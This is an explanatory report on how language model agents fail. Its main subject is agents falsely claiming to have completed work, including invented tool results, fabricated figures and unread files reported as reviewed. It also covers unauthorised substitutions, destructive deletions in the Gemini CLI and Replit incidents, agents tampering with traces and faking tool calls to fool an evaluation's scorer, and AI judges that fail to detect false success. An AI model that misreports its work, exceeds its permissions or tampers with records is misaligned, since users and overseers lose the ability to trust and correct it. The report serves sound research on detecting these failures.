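# How language model agents fail: false claims of compliance, substituted actions and context pollution

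## How language model agents work, and the study that named these failures

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request for an action, outside software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next output. Companies use agents to query databases, edit files, write code and answer customers.

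Three kinds of failure recur in language model agents. An agent may claim that it carried out an instruction when it did not, which this report calls hallucinated compliance. It may replace something missing or unavailable with a plausible alternative that nobody authorised (over-helpfulness substitution). Irrelevant, stale or false material in the text it is working from may also worsen its performance (context pollution). The vocabulary for the last two comes from JV Roig, a researcher at the company Kamiwaza AI, who read the records of 900 agent runs by hand. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) sorts the failures into four patterns, including over-helpfulness and context pollution.

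### One run, step by step

A model's context is all the text it has available when it produces an output. The model has no other view of the files or databases it works on, so it can only guess at anything it has not read through a tool.

One of the tasks in Roig's study shows how a run goes. The software first fills the context with a system prompt, meaning standing instructions from the developer, and a description of every available tool. Roig's agents had 29 tools, for files, Python code, databases, the web and version control, and the descriptions took up a little over 2,000 tokens. Then comes the user's instruction. The agent is to find out how many orders above a certain amount came from customers in a certain region, and to write the number to a file in JSON, a plain-text format for named values. The database has four tables (companies, products, customers, orders), and nothing in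 the instruction indicates which of them matter. A clean run looks like this:

1. The model requests the database's schema, the list of its tables and columns. The software fetches it and adds it to the context.
2. The model requests a list of the distinct region codes in the customer table, to make sure that the region in the instruction exists under that name.
3. The model requests a query that joins orders to customers, filters by region and amount, and counts what remains. Back comes a number.
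4. The model requests the creation of the file, with the number in it. The tool returns a confirmation that it wrote the file.
5. The model outputs ordinary text with no request in it, to the effect that the count is so many and the file is in place. The loop ends.

Each request in steps 1 to 4 is a tool call, which is structured text that gives a tool's name and its inputs. The model writes this text, and the software runs the tool. If the text is malformed, the software returns an error message instead of carrying out the action. In one of Roig's runs, the agent left out a closing brace in its first request and failed to fix it in 19 more attempts, at which point the run hit its limit. The execution trace, or trajectory, is the complete record of a run, from the instructions through every output, tool call and tool result to the final message.

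### How the message and the environment come apart

The environment state is the actual condition of the files, databases or accounts after a run. The model generates its final message about that state from its context, as it does all its other output, and the software passes the message to the user unchanged. Nothing in the basic loop checks the message against the environment state.

A tool result may cover less than the user cares about. The confirmation in step 4 shows that a file exists, but not that the number inside is right. In two of the 30 runs of this task that Roig read with Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, the agent filtered by each order's identification number instead of its amount and got the wrong answer. Such an error is hard to spot in the output. *Benchmarking Leadership in Open and Proprietary Models* (Lewis, 2026) shows a correct and an incorrect output file for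 a similar question about revenue. The files have the same name, key and format, and differ only in the figure, which is 10000 in one and 500 in the other. A tool can also run successfully without accomplishing the task. In another Maverick run, a Python script finished without any error, but the directory it should have created was missing.

Sometimes an agent's message contradicts correct information already in its context. One instruction in Roig's study required a total with a decimal point. Maverick wrote 306765 to the file, read the file back as a check and got 306765, then reported in its final message that the saved result was 306765.0. The error is small, but the message describes a file that follows the instruction when the actual file does not.

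When a run fails, the final message can go either way. If the agent reports the task as completed, the run is a false success. If the agent states that it did not complete the task, the run is an honest failure. Roig prints a trace of the honest kind, in which the agent wrote an empty value to the file and explained in its message that it could not calculate the total. (The reason it gave, a missing table, was mistaken, but the user at least knew that there was no answer.)

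To tell the two apart without trusting the agent's message, a user would have to open the file and redo the work, or read the trace. Many users will probably rely on the message instead, because they gave the task to an agent to avoid doing it themselves and because traces are long. According to Roig, a single trace typically runs to tens of thousands of tokens, or hundreds of thousands for models that reason at length before they act.

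### The KAMI study

Roig's traces come from the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI) v0.1, a benchmark, or set of automatically scored test tasks. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) had introduced it two months earlier with results for 35 model configurations. The benchmark has 19 question templates. Software fills each template 30 times with random file names, amounts, regions and data, which makes 570 test items, and a model normally goes through the whole suite eight times. The randomisation guards against contamination, in which a benchmark's questions and answers appear in a model's training data and the model may recall them without being able to do the task. Because the software also computes the right answer when it creates each item, scoring needs no human or AI judge.

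For most of these tasks, the scoring software compares the output file with the answer key and does not check the agent's final message. An agent that fails therefore scores zero whether it admits the failure or claims success, so a KAMI score does not measure how often agents misreport their work. To learn that from the benchmark, researchers have to read the traces.

The December study did that for ten of the 19 templates, which Roig chose as direct tests of agentic ability. Of the other nine, two are basic sanity checks, two are versions of the database tasks with hints, three test output format, and two, listed in Lewis's overview of the suite, ask for particular words from a text file. Each model ran each scenario about 240 times, in eight passes of 30 items. Roig drew 30 of those runs at random for each model and scenario, which gives the 900 traces across three models and ten scenarios.

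All runs used the same settings. An agent had at most 20 rounds, each consisting of one model output, and could make one tool call per round. The temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, was 0.4, somewhat below the usual default of about 0.7. The context could hold 32,000 tokens. All three models ran in non-thinking mode, which means they did not generate extended reasoning before answering.

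Roig chose models with different levels of performance. On the full benchmark, IBM's Granite 4 Small scored 58.5%, Llama 4 Maverick scored 74.6%, and DeepSeek V3.1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 92.2%. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 30 in each scenario. CSV files are tables saved as plain text.

| Task | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
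| Create two files in a directory that does not exist yet | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Create a tree of directories and files | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Copy two given lines from a long text file | 24 | 29 | 27 |
| Copy seven given lines from a longer one | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| Count customers and average their ages from one CSV file | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| Answer six questions from four CSV files | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Answer one question from four CSV files, three of them irrelevant | 2 | 21 | 30 |
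| Answer one question from a database of four tables | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Answer six questions from a database of the same design | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| Answer one question from six tables, three of them irrelevant | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Total, out of 300 | 146 | 217 | 261 |

Roig's counts add up to 624 successes and 276 failures across the 900 traces. The study's evidence about failure comes from the 276 failed traces, which are unevenly spread across the models: 154 from Granite, 83 from Maverick and 39 from DeepSeek.

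Roig read the traces without predefined categories, noting each pattern and whether it recurred. Roig started with Granite's traces, then read DeepSeek's and Maverick's, checking whether patterns seen in a later model also occurred in an earlier one. The analysis produced four archetypes, which are patterns of failure that recur across models and tasks. Premature action without grounding is acting on a guess, for example about the name of a database column, instead of checking with a tool call. Over-helpfulness is substituting something plausible for something missing, as when an agent cannot find a company in the database and reports on one with a similar name. Context pollution occurs when files or tables that look relevant but are not needed (distractors) mislead agents into using them in their calculations. Fragile execution covers malformed tool calls, endlessly repeating text and botched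 recovery from errors, mostly when the agent has copied large blocks of data into its own code or has been debugging for many rounds.

### How far the study can be trusted

Roig mistakenly calls Granite 4 Small "dense", meaning that all of its 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) help produce every token. In its announcement of the Granite 4.0 family, IBM describes Granite-4.0-H-Small as a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters are active at a time, in this case 9 billion of the 32 billion. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* gives the same figures. The two names clearly refer to the same model, since Lewis lists Granite-4.0-H-Small with a KAMI score of 58.51%.

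The mistake matters for one of Roig's main conclusions, that scale alone does not predict how reliable an agent is. All three models are mixtures of experts, so the study has no dense model to compare them with. Maverick has more than twelve times as many total parameters as Granite (400 billion against 32 billion), but not quite twice as many active parameters (17 billion against 9 billion). Roig's example of a large model doing hardly better than a small one is the task with six questions and four CSV files, where Maverick succeeded twice and Granite once, but Maverick was well ahead over all ten tasks. The older DeepSeek V3 is better evidence for the conclusion, because it scored 59.4% and its successor, V3.1, scored 92.2%, although by Roig's account they have the same architecture.

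Thirty runs is also a small sample for any single cell of the table. Roig reports all eight passes by DeepSeek on the six-question database task, and the number of successes in 30 runs ranged from 12 to 20. A difference of a few runs between two models on one task is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Roig's reading of the traces is harder to check. Roig reports no measure of agreement between independent readers, so we can't know whether a second person would have found the same four archetypes or sorted the same traces into them. Roig also does not report how many of the failures belong to each archetype. The notes contain at least one contradiction. A rule against making several tool calls at once had been accidentally left out of the system prompt, and Roig writes that only Maverick ever tried to make such calls. Yet the notes on Granite's failures at copying lines quote the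 error message that such an attempt triggers. Roig has promised to release all 900 traces, which would allow others to repeat the work.

Kamiwaza AI, where Roig works, developed KAMI jointly with Signal65, the firm that published Lewis's report, and the study ends with a call for more evaluation of this kind. Kamiwaza's stake in KAMI is a reason for more caution about that recommendation than about the findings, because the answer key determines whether a run failed. Roig also discloses that generative AI wrote about 30% of the text, including first drafts of the abstract, introduction, methodology and conclusion, and produced the tables from the raw data. Human researchers wrote most of the rest, including the notes on individual scenarios, which deserve more weight than the summaries where the two differ. Roig first tried using AI to analyze the traces but dropped it, because the models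 produced plausible patterns, with references to specific runs, that did not always hold up when the researchers checked them.

Finally, the three models all date from 2025, and their failure rates are no guide to those of agents in use in late 2026. Roig planned a version 0.2 of the benchmark, but the follow-up that Lewis published in January 2026 still used v0.1. It added 39 models to the original 31, and GPT-5 came first with 95.7%. Two of its results make it hard to correct the failure rates simply for the models' age. GPT-5.1 scored 48.2% without extended reasoning and 76.2% with a medium amount of it, so running all three models without it may have lowered some of their scores considerably. A newer model is also not necessarily more reliable on these tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 45.4%, far below the 74.0% of its predecessor, Claude Haiku 3.5. Accuracy figures also cannot show whether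 a newer model's failures still follow the same four patterns.

### A name that is not among the four

"Hallucinated compliance" is best taken as a descriptive label for any case where an agent claims to have carried out an instruction but the trace or the environment state shows that it did not. It is not one of Roig's four archetypes. The closest label, "hallucination / placeholder completion", appears in the notes on Maverick and describes runs in which the agent filled the answer file with invented content, but it did not become one of the final four. A search of recent preprints for the phrase "hallucinated compliance" found no paper that uses or defines it.

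This behaviour is well known under other names. Benchmarks that check both the agent's final message and the state of the environment measure it as false success. The subtitle of *The Compliance Gap* (2026) refers to AI systems that promise to follow process instructions and then do not. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which catalogues hallucinations in agents, includes a related category called "unfaithful to the task instruction". It covers cases where an agent completes the first parts of a task, silently skips an impossible last part, and submits the result as if it were complete. In most of these cases, the agent's recorded reasoning gave no sign that it had noticed the last part was impossible.

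## Claiming to have done what was not done

Hallucinated compliance occurs when an agent claims to have performed an action or met a requirement, but the trace or environment state contradicts the claim. The claim is usually in the final message, but it can also appear earlier in the run or in a file the agent delivers as its result. For example, "I have sent the email" is false if the trace contains no call to the email tool. "I have refunded you" is false if the database contains no refund, regardless of how many calls the agent made.

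Two published terms each cover part of this failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false success, which is a false claim that the whole task succeeded, and uses a program to check the environment state. In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of this. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) uses "overclaiming" for a final response that asserts an action or a level of completion contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context, whatever the quality of the work. An agent that finds every fault in a program but falsely claims to have read a file has overclaimed without producing a false success, because the task succeeded.

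Neither condition refers to the agent's intent, and Smyth and colleagues leave it out as well. The same trace could come from an agent that lost track of a failed call, one that produced the sentence that normally ends such a task, or one that set out to mislead. The user who relied on the message is equally badly off in each case. A confession doesn't establish intent either. *Scheming in the wild*, a 2026 collection of incidents from public sources, includes an AI that admitted inventing the results of a backtest (a trial of a trading strategy on past data), with win rates, profits and dates, "to sound authoritative". Anyone with the trace could check that no backtest ran, but the stated motive is only more text from the same model. *Scheming in the wild* files the case under strategic deception, but whether agents deceive is a separate question that needs other evidence.

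The first condition can be hard to check because it's not always clear whether an agent has asserted anything. Advani sorted the closing messages of 1,730 failed customer-service runs by their wording, using phrases such as "successfully" to identify claims of success and phrases such as "unable" to identify admissions. In 361 runs, about a fifth, the message matched both sets of phrases or neither. The method worked fairly well for the clearer messages. In a sample of 200, human readers agreed with the automatic label 91.5% of the time.

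### The forms it takes

In the simplest cases, the agent never makes the tool call. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports runs in which the agent said a task was complete although the trace contained none of the required calls. In AppWorld, a set of simulated tasks in email, shopping and payment apps, Advani found a variant in which agents looked things up, changed nothing, and then recorded the task as a success.

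In one of Roig's traces, Llama 4 Maverick said it would extract some lines from a text and write them to a file. It then printed Python code as ordinary text, without the markers that turn text into a tool call, so the software had nothing to run. This would have been hallucinated compliance if the agent had then claimed that the file was ready, but it only said what it was going to do.

An agent can also skip a required tool call and still get the right answer. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) reports tests of agents that lacked a tool they needed for the task. The researchers checked by hand 100 cases counted as false positives, in which agents carried on without the tool and often produced correct output. In 91 of them, the agent gave a final answer without calling any required tool. The tasks came from public datasets, so the models may have remembered the answers from training.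 If the agent adds that it looked the answer up in a database, that claim is false even when the answer is right. Without such a claim, a correct answer is not hallucinated compliance.

Sometimes the agent does make the call, the call fails, and the agent presents a result anyway. Granite 4 Small had to add up the orders from one region in Roig's CSV task. It tried to run a line of Python that added 123.45 and 67.89, and the tool returned a syntax error. The agent then ran a one-line program that printed "Hello World", which worked, and wrote 191.34 to the answer file as the regional total. That is the sum of the two numbers in the code that had failed. (The addition, at least, is correct.)

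Agents may also invent a tool result. In one run, Maverick kept writing after its tool call instead of letting the software run the tool. It wrote "Let's wait for the tool result" and then supplied the result itself, an error message, before its output broke down into repeated fragments. An invented success does more harm. In the data-leakage study, an agent clicked a Pay button and claimed to see a dialog confirming the payment, though no tool output contained one. It then created real calendar events from reservation details it had never observed. A user who opened the calendar would have seen what looked like confirmation of the booking.

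Agents can also invent content that does not look like a tool result. After failing to debug its code for the customer-counting task, Maverick wrote in its trace that it would proceed "with a hypothetical example" of 100 customers with an average age of 35.5. It then put those numbers in the answer file without the word "hypothetical".

In longer tasks, agents may do most of the work but report having done all of it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, paraphrases a Reddit post about an agent that reported updating 15 files. The user later found that in one of them the agent had defined a function but never called it, so the change had no effect. *MIRAGE-Bench* catalogues the same behaviour in tasks whose last part is impossible, but nothing seems to have prevented the agent in the Reddit post from finishing. These false reports are hard to notice because a user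 who opens two or three of the files will probably find them correct.

In the last form, the agent does the work but misdescribes it, as in the Maverick run that reported 306765.0 for a file containing 306765. Maverick calculated the total correctly in Python but hit syntax errors when it tried to save the file from its code. It then typed the file's contents by hand, without the ".0" that the instruction required, read the file back and declared it correct.

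The two are numerically equal, and someone who only wanted the total would lose nothing. But the requirement was about the format, so the run counted as a failure. The trace shows that the agent had just read the file, which rules out the most forgiving explanation, that it lacked information.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes two errors in the numbers reported in papers written by AI research agents. A number is fabricated if no experiment produced it, and misattributed if an experiment produced it but the paper assigns it to the wrong experiment, metric or run. A reviewer who searches the logs should find no trace of a fabricated number, but a misattributed one will be there, so the reviewer also has to check what it measured.

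### Neighbouring failures

Hallucinated compliance is a false statement by an agent about its own work, whereas factual hallucination is a false statement about the world or about a text the model has been working from. An agent that gives the wrong year for a treaty has hallucinated a fact. If it gives the right year but claims to have consulted an archive it never opened, it has hallucinated compliance. Smyth and colleagues note that the evidence against an overclaim is already in the agent's context, in the record of its tool calls. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate business software, has separate labels for claiming an action that is absent from the trace, claiming success against the evidence, and describing a state that does not exist, such as a file the agent never created. It classes these separately from errors in which the agent forgets a state that does exist.

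In an honest failure, the agent admits that it failed instead of making a false claim. Advani uses the same label more broadly, to include handing the customer to a human and closing with a question such as "shall I proceed?" An agent that ends with that question has neither admitted failure nor claimed success. Smyth and colleagues describe a less innocent behaviour, omission, in which the agent leaves part of the work undone and delivers the result without mentioning the gap. Under the two conditions above, an omission is not hallucinated compliance, because the agent has asserted nothing false. But it can mislead a user just as badly, and a measurement that counts only explicit claims will favour agents that don't mention what they left undone.

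Some false claims are about an agent's abilities instead of its actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* calls this "tooling misrepresentation" and gives the example of an agent that told a user something false about its ability to send email. Such claims made up 3.1% of the user reports in the study, compared with 10.3% for false accounts of what the agent had done. An agent with no email tool misrepresents its abilities if it says "I can email the supplier" and falsely claims compliance if it says "I have emailed the supplier".

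Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, tested how readily models claim powers they don't have. Lee gave eight models the role of an assistant at a water park, a bar, a library and similar places, without telling them what they could or could not do, and had them respond to people in trouble. Lee ran each of the 17 situations 100 times per model. A reply counted as a claim if the model presented itself as the one acting, as in "I'll call the police", or even offered to act, as in "I can help contact venue management". One situation was a confrontation after unwanted touching at a pool. When both parties spoke in the conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash made such a claim in all 100 sessions and GPT-5.6 in none. In scenes of violence between partners, no model made one in more than 40 of 100 sessions, and most did so rarely or never.

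Lee's explanation is that training has taught models a specific response to domestic violence, such as referring people to a helpline, but they have to improvise at a water park. The findings fit this, but the 100 sessions in each condition repeat a single situation, so a high figure may reflect something particular to that scene. Many of the counted replies are also promises, such as "I'll call the police," which becomes hallucinated compliance only when the model says it has called them.

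Claims about capabilities and claims about actions can be hard to separate. *Scheming in the wild* reports that, over several months, xAI's model Grok told users about review queues, ticket numbers and 48-to-72-hour timelines for edits they had submitted to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia. No such systems existed, or at least Grok had no access to any. Telling a user that an edit is waiting in one of these queues misstates both what the model can do and what has happened to the edit.

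An agent can also do the reverse, refusing a request in its message while carrying it out with a tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a customer's records. The agent replies that company policy forbids it, but the same output contains the call that deletes them. Someone who read only the message would conclude that the agent had acted safely, and a safety test that scored only the text would pass it.

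In the data-leakage study, an agent handling a sensitive customer case reported that it had told the customer about a specialised review "without revealing internal risk flags". The researchers mark that report as false and conclude that evaluators should judge a run by what the agent actually sent. This is also hallucinated compliance, because the agent claimed to have met a requirement that it broke. The term does not cover an agent that refuses to follow a rule and makes no claim to have followed it.

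### Where the definition comes under strain

Suppose an agent calls a tool to save a file, the tool returns "success" without saving it, and the agent reports that it has saved the file. The environment state shows that the report is false, so the run meets both conditions and counts as a false success in Advani's sense. Smyth and colleagues would not call it an overclaim, because everything in the agent's context supported the report. From the user's point of view, it makes sense to count the run, since the file is missing either way. But a comparison of how faithfully different models report their work should exclude it, and researchers need the trace as well as the environment state to identify such runs.

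The faulty source may be another agent. Many systems now let an agent hand part of its work to subagents, which are further copies of a model with narrower tasks. Subagents report back in the same kind of text as any tool. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. The main agent's report may then agree with the information in its context but misdescribe what the system as a whole did.

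The claim "all tests pass" can be true and still mislead. Tests are small programs that check whether other code works, and software usually reports an empty test as passed because nothing in it can fail. An agent that writes ten empty tests and runs them can truthfully report that all ten pass. If it writes "I have added the tests you asked for, and they pass", it has claimed to meet a requirement that it did not meet, and the run is hallucinated compliance. If it writes only "all tests pass", the sentence is true and the run is closer to an omission. The classification can therefore depend on a few words, even though the user learns equally little about the code in both cases. It is probably fairest to read the claim in light of the instruction, because a user who asked for tests will take "all tests pass" to mean that something has been checked.

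*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a final report can combine several steps and refer to different files or to earlier states. An agent may run real tests, see them pass, edit the code once more and then report that the tests pass. The trace contains the successful run, but that run tested a version the user did not receive. The report should be checked against the delivered version, because the user will assume it describes that one. Whether the claim is false depends on what the last edit did, and finding out would require running the tests again.

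### Two incidents from July 2025

In the two best-known cases of agents destroying a user's data, people accused the agent of lying or hallucinating, but hallucinated compliance was only part of what happened in each case.

In the first incident, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, had permanently deleted his files after misreading a failed attempt to create a folder (AI Incident Database, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*). According to Gupta's technical analysis, described in a news report preserved in the database, the agent then tried to move his files into the folder, which did not exist. When the destination is missing, the Windows move command renames the file to the destination's name, so each file overwrote the one before it until only the last was left.

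Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its work. The agent tried and failed, then wrote a long message admitting that it had "misinterpreted" its move commands "as successful" and had sent the files to "an unknown location". A reader quoted the message in the Hacker News discussion of *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the post Gupta wrote as anuraag2601.

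Judging by the environment state, any earlier message that the files were in their new folder would meet both conditions for hallucinated compliance. It would also resemble the case of the misleading tool, because the move commands did something other than what the agent expected. Listing the folder's contents after the first file was moved would have exposed the problem. In its confession, the agent admitted failure but said the files were in an unknown location. If Gupta's analysis is right, this was an important error, because the agent had overwritten them.

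The other incident involved Replit, a company whose agent builds software from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was posting publicly about his experience with it. According to TechTarget, he complained on 17 July that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and "lying about our unit test". In later posts, he said it had deleted the production database, the one the live service runs on, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. He included what appeared to be screenshots of the agent admitting it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) also reports his claim that the agent deleted the database although he had told it not to change any code without permission.

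The deletion broke an instruction, but it is hallucinated compliance only if the agent also claimed to have respected the freeze. The agent's claim about the unit tests is a better candidate. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes a post in which Lemkin wrote that the agent had claimed the tests passed and that he caught it when batch processing failed. That failure is good evidence that the software was broken, but weaker evidence about the tests, because code can pass its tests and still fail in use. Only the trace would show whether the agent ran the tests and what the results were.

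Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. He recovered the data himself. The agent had denied a capability that the system had, the opposite of the claims in Lee's study. Lemkin thought the agent might have made the answer up or might not have known about the option, and the definition applies in either case.

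Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, called it unacceptable and announced safeguards, including an automatic separation between development and production databases. His statement, as Fortune quotes it, does not address the tests or the fake reports, so the evidence for those is Lemkin's posts and screenshots. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records, still uses "reportedly" when describing the deletion.

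### From o3 to the models of 2026

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the non-profit research lab Transluce, drew wide attention to this behaviour. The researchers tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 without giving it a tool to run code. The model still claimed repeatedly that it had run Python code to get its answers, in some cases on its own laptop. When the user questioned the claim, the model often defended it with more invented details.

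Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that it trained the model on impossible tasks with a reward for admitting failure. The o3 study covers an older model, but the behaviour has persisted. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 5 models includes scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work.

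Smyth and colleagues tested twelve recent models for such false claims, including Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service, and report how it scoped the review. All the files fit in each model's context, so lack of room cannot explain why a file went unread. The researchers counted a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in any tool result. When a run left files untouched, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final reply and any saved report with the list of those files.

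In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the omission in 213, and disclosed it in 152.

Which model did best depends on whether omissions count. Grok 4.6 made an explicit false claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but did not mention the gap in 54 more. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the other 25, so it misled least often when omissions are counted. The three GPT-5.6 models together claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. This figure doesn't show whether OpenAI's training after o3 had an effect, because nobody has run o3 on the same tasks, and claiming to have read every file is a different kind of false claim from claiming to have run code.

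The false claims hid defects that the agents had missed. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. When agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% when they touched every file. When agents admitted that their review was incomplete, they missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew there was more to check.

These figures should not be taken as estimates for everyday use. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus models, which may have biased the results against those models. They also made the collections large and scattered, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The benchmark does establish that current models from several companies claim to have done complete reviews when they have not, even though the tasks are feasible and nothing in the prompt pressures them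 to mislead.

All of this evidence depends on an accurate trace. A trace can refute an agent's claim only if the software recorded it and the agent could not change it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Some of them expected the evaluation's scorer to read their traces and tested ways to tamper with those traces. Smyth and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

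## How often agents report false success, and how well it is detected

Advani gives the most detailed count of false successes, using two benchmarks, tau2-bench and AppWorld. In tau2-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, an online shop or a phone company, and another language model plays the customer. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The agents failed in 1,730 of these runs, of which 616 were false successes, 753 were honest failures and 361 were ambiguous. Advani defines honest failure broadly, to include handing the customer to a human.

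False successes therefore made up 35.6% of failures but only 6.2% of all runs. The first figure shows how agents behave once something has gone wrong, and the second shows how often a customer would get a false report. A customer who has just been told that the job is done would want to know what share of such claims are false. That share is 7.0% if all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success, and higher if some did not.

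### How reliable the labels are

The program that sorted the closing messages looked only for set phrases. It treated "has been" as a claim of success and "I am sorry" as an admission of failure. A reader checked a sample of 200 by hand, choosing each label before seeing the program's, and agreed with 92 of the 100 "false success" labels and 91 of the 100 "honest failure" labels.

Advani also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here chance alone would produce agreement in nearly half the cases, so the published counts give a kappa of about 0.84, a difference too small to matter. GPT-5, working from the same definitions, agreed with the human labels in 83.5% of cases, less often than the list of phrases did.

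The check left out the 361 ambiguous messages. If they were all false successes, false successes would rise to 56.5% of failures and 9.9% of all runs.

A bigger uncertainty is what the agents did in these runs. The label applies whenever the agent sends a confident message and the task fails, and a task can fail in many ways. If an agent owes a customer $68, refunds $86 and reports that it has issued the refund, the run counts as a false success even though the agent did issue a refund. The 616 cases may include both mistakes like this one and runs in which the agent changed nothing, and Advani does not count them separately.

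### Differences between settings and models

In the phone company tasks, agents failed in 442 of 4,050 runs but claimed success in only 15 of those failures, about 3%. They claimed success in almost half of their failures in the airline and retail tasks.

| Setting | Runs | Failures | False successes as a share of failures | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 9.8% |
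| tau2-bench, retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10.4% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| tau2-bench, total | 9,876 | 1,730 | 35.6% | 6.2% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 3,510 | 1,879 with a stated outcome | 75.8% | 40.6% |

(For retail, Advani gives 47% in one place and 48% in another. The last column follows from the published counts and percentages.)

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the environment and check its state. A customer whose phone still has no signal can tell the agent, giving it a chance to correct itself before the conversation ends. This could plausibly explain the low figure, but Advani presents it only as a hypothesis. The data include just one such setting, and its tasks differ in other ways, such as involving troubleshooting a device instead of changing a booking or an order. Agents may also hand over to a human more often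 when troubleshooting fails, and handovers are labelled honest.

Models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The two Claude models did so in 30–35%, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 in roughly 40–50%. Since these are shares of failures, a model that rarely fails can have a high percentage and still give few users a false report. The Qwen model generates extended reasoning before it answers, so such reasoning alone does not prevent false reports. In its false successes, the model often reasoned that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

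The figure is much higher on AppWorld, the set of simulated email, shopping and payment tasks. Its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so nobody has to interpret a message to tell which they claimed. Advani started with 8,190 runs by four agent designs and excluded two designs that always wrote "success" when they finished. When the other two designs failed a task, they wrote "success" 1,425 times and "fail" 454 times, a false success rate of 75.8%.

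This percentage leaves out 1,042 runs in which agents of the same two designs stopped without writing anything. If those runs also failed, as seems likely, the share of failures reported as successes falls to 49%, close to the airline and retail figures. These false reports still make up 40.6% of all runs, far more than in tau2-bench, because these agents failed much more often. When they wrote "success", they were wrong 71% of the time.

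The models behind these runs (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) date from 2023 and 2024, so the AppWorld figures are poor evidence about current agents. Comparisons within the benchmark may be better evidence. False successes made up 94.5% of the labelled failures in tasks with the music app Spotify and 65.2% in tasks with Amazon. Advani suggests that an agent can more easily present a failure as a success in tasks that mostly involve looking things up than in tasks that require an order or a payment. The share of false successes was also higher on easy tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest ones (70.1%).

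### AI judges and a simple text classifier

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model read the trace and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge received the whole trace in some conditions and only part of it in others, and in some it had to work through a checklist or go through the conversation turn by turn.

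The measure of detection was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

No judge did much better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.640, when it could not see the agent's closing message, and the other four judges scored between 0.46 and 0.57. Three judges also received the task's specification, including the list of expected actions. Their best score with it was only 0.632, although being able to compare the list with the tool calls in the trace should have made the job much easier.

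Advani attributes the errors to the judges treating confident language as evidence of success. Among failed runs, they consistently rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes. This alone does not show poor judgment, because an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed. Hiding the closing message is a better test. This raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.640 and helped GPT-4o and o3-mini, but it made almost no difference to Llama's score and lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Confident language probably explains some of the errors, but the judges still did badly without the closing message.

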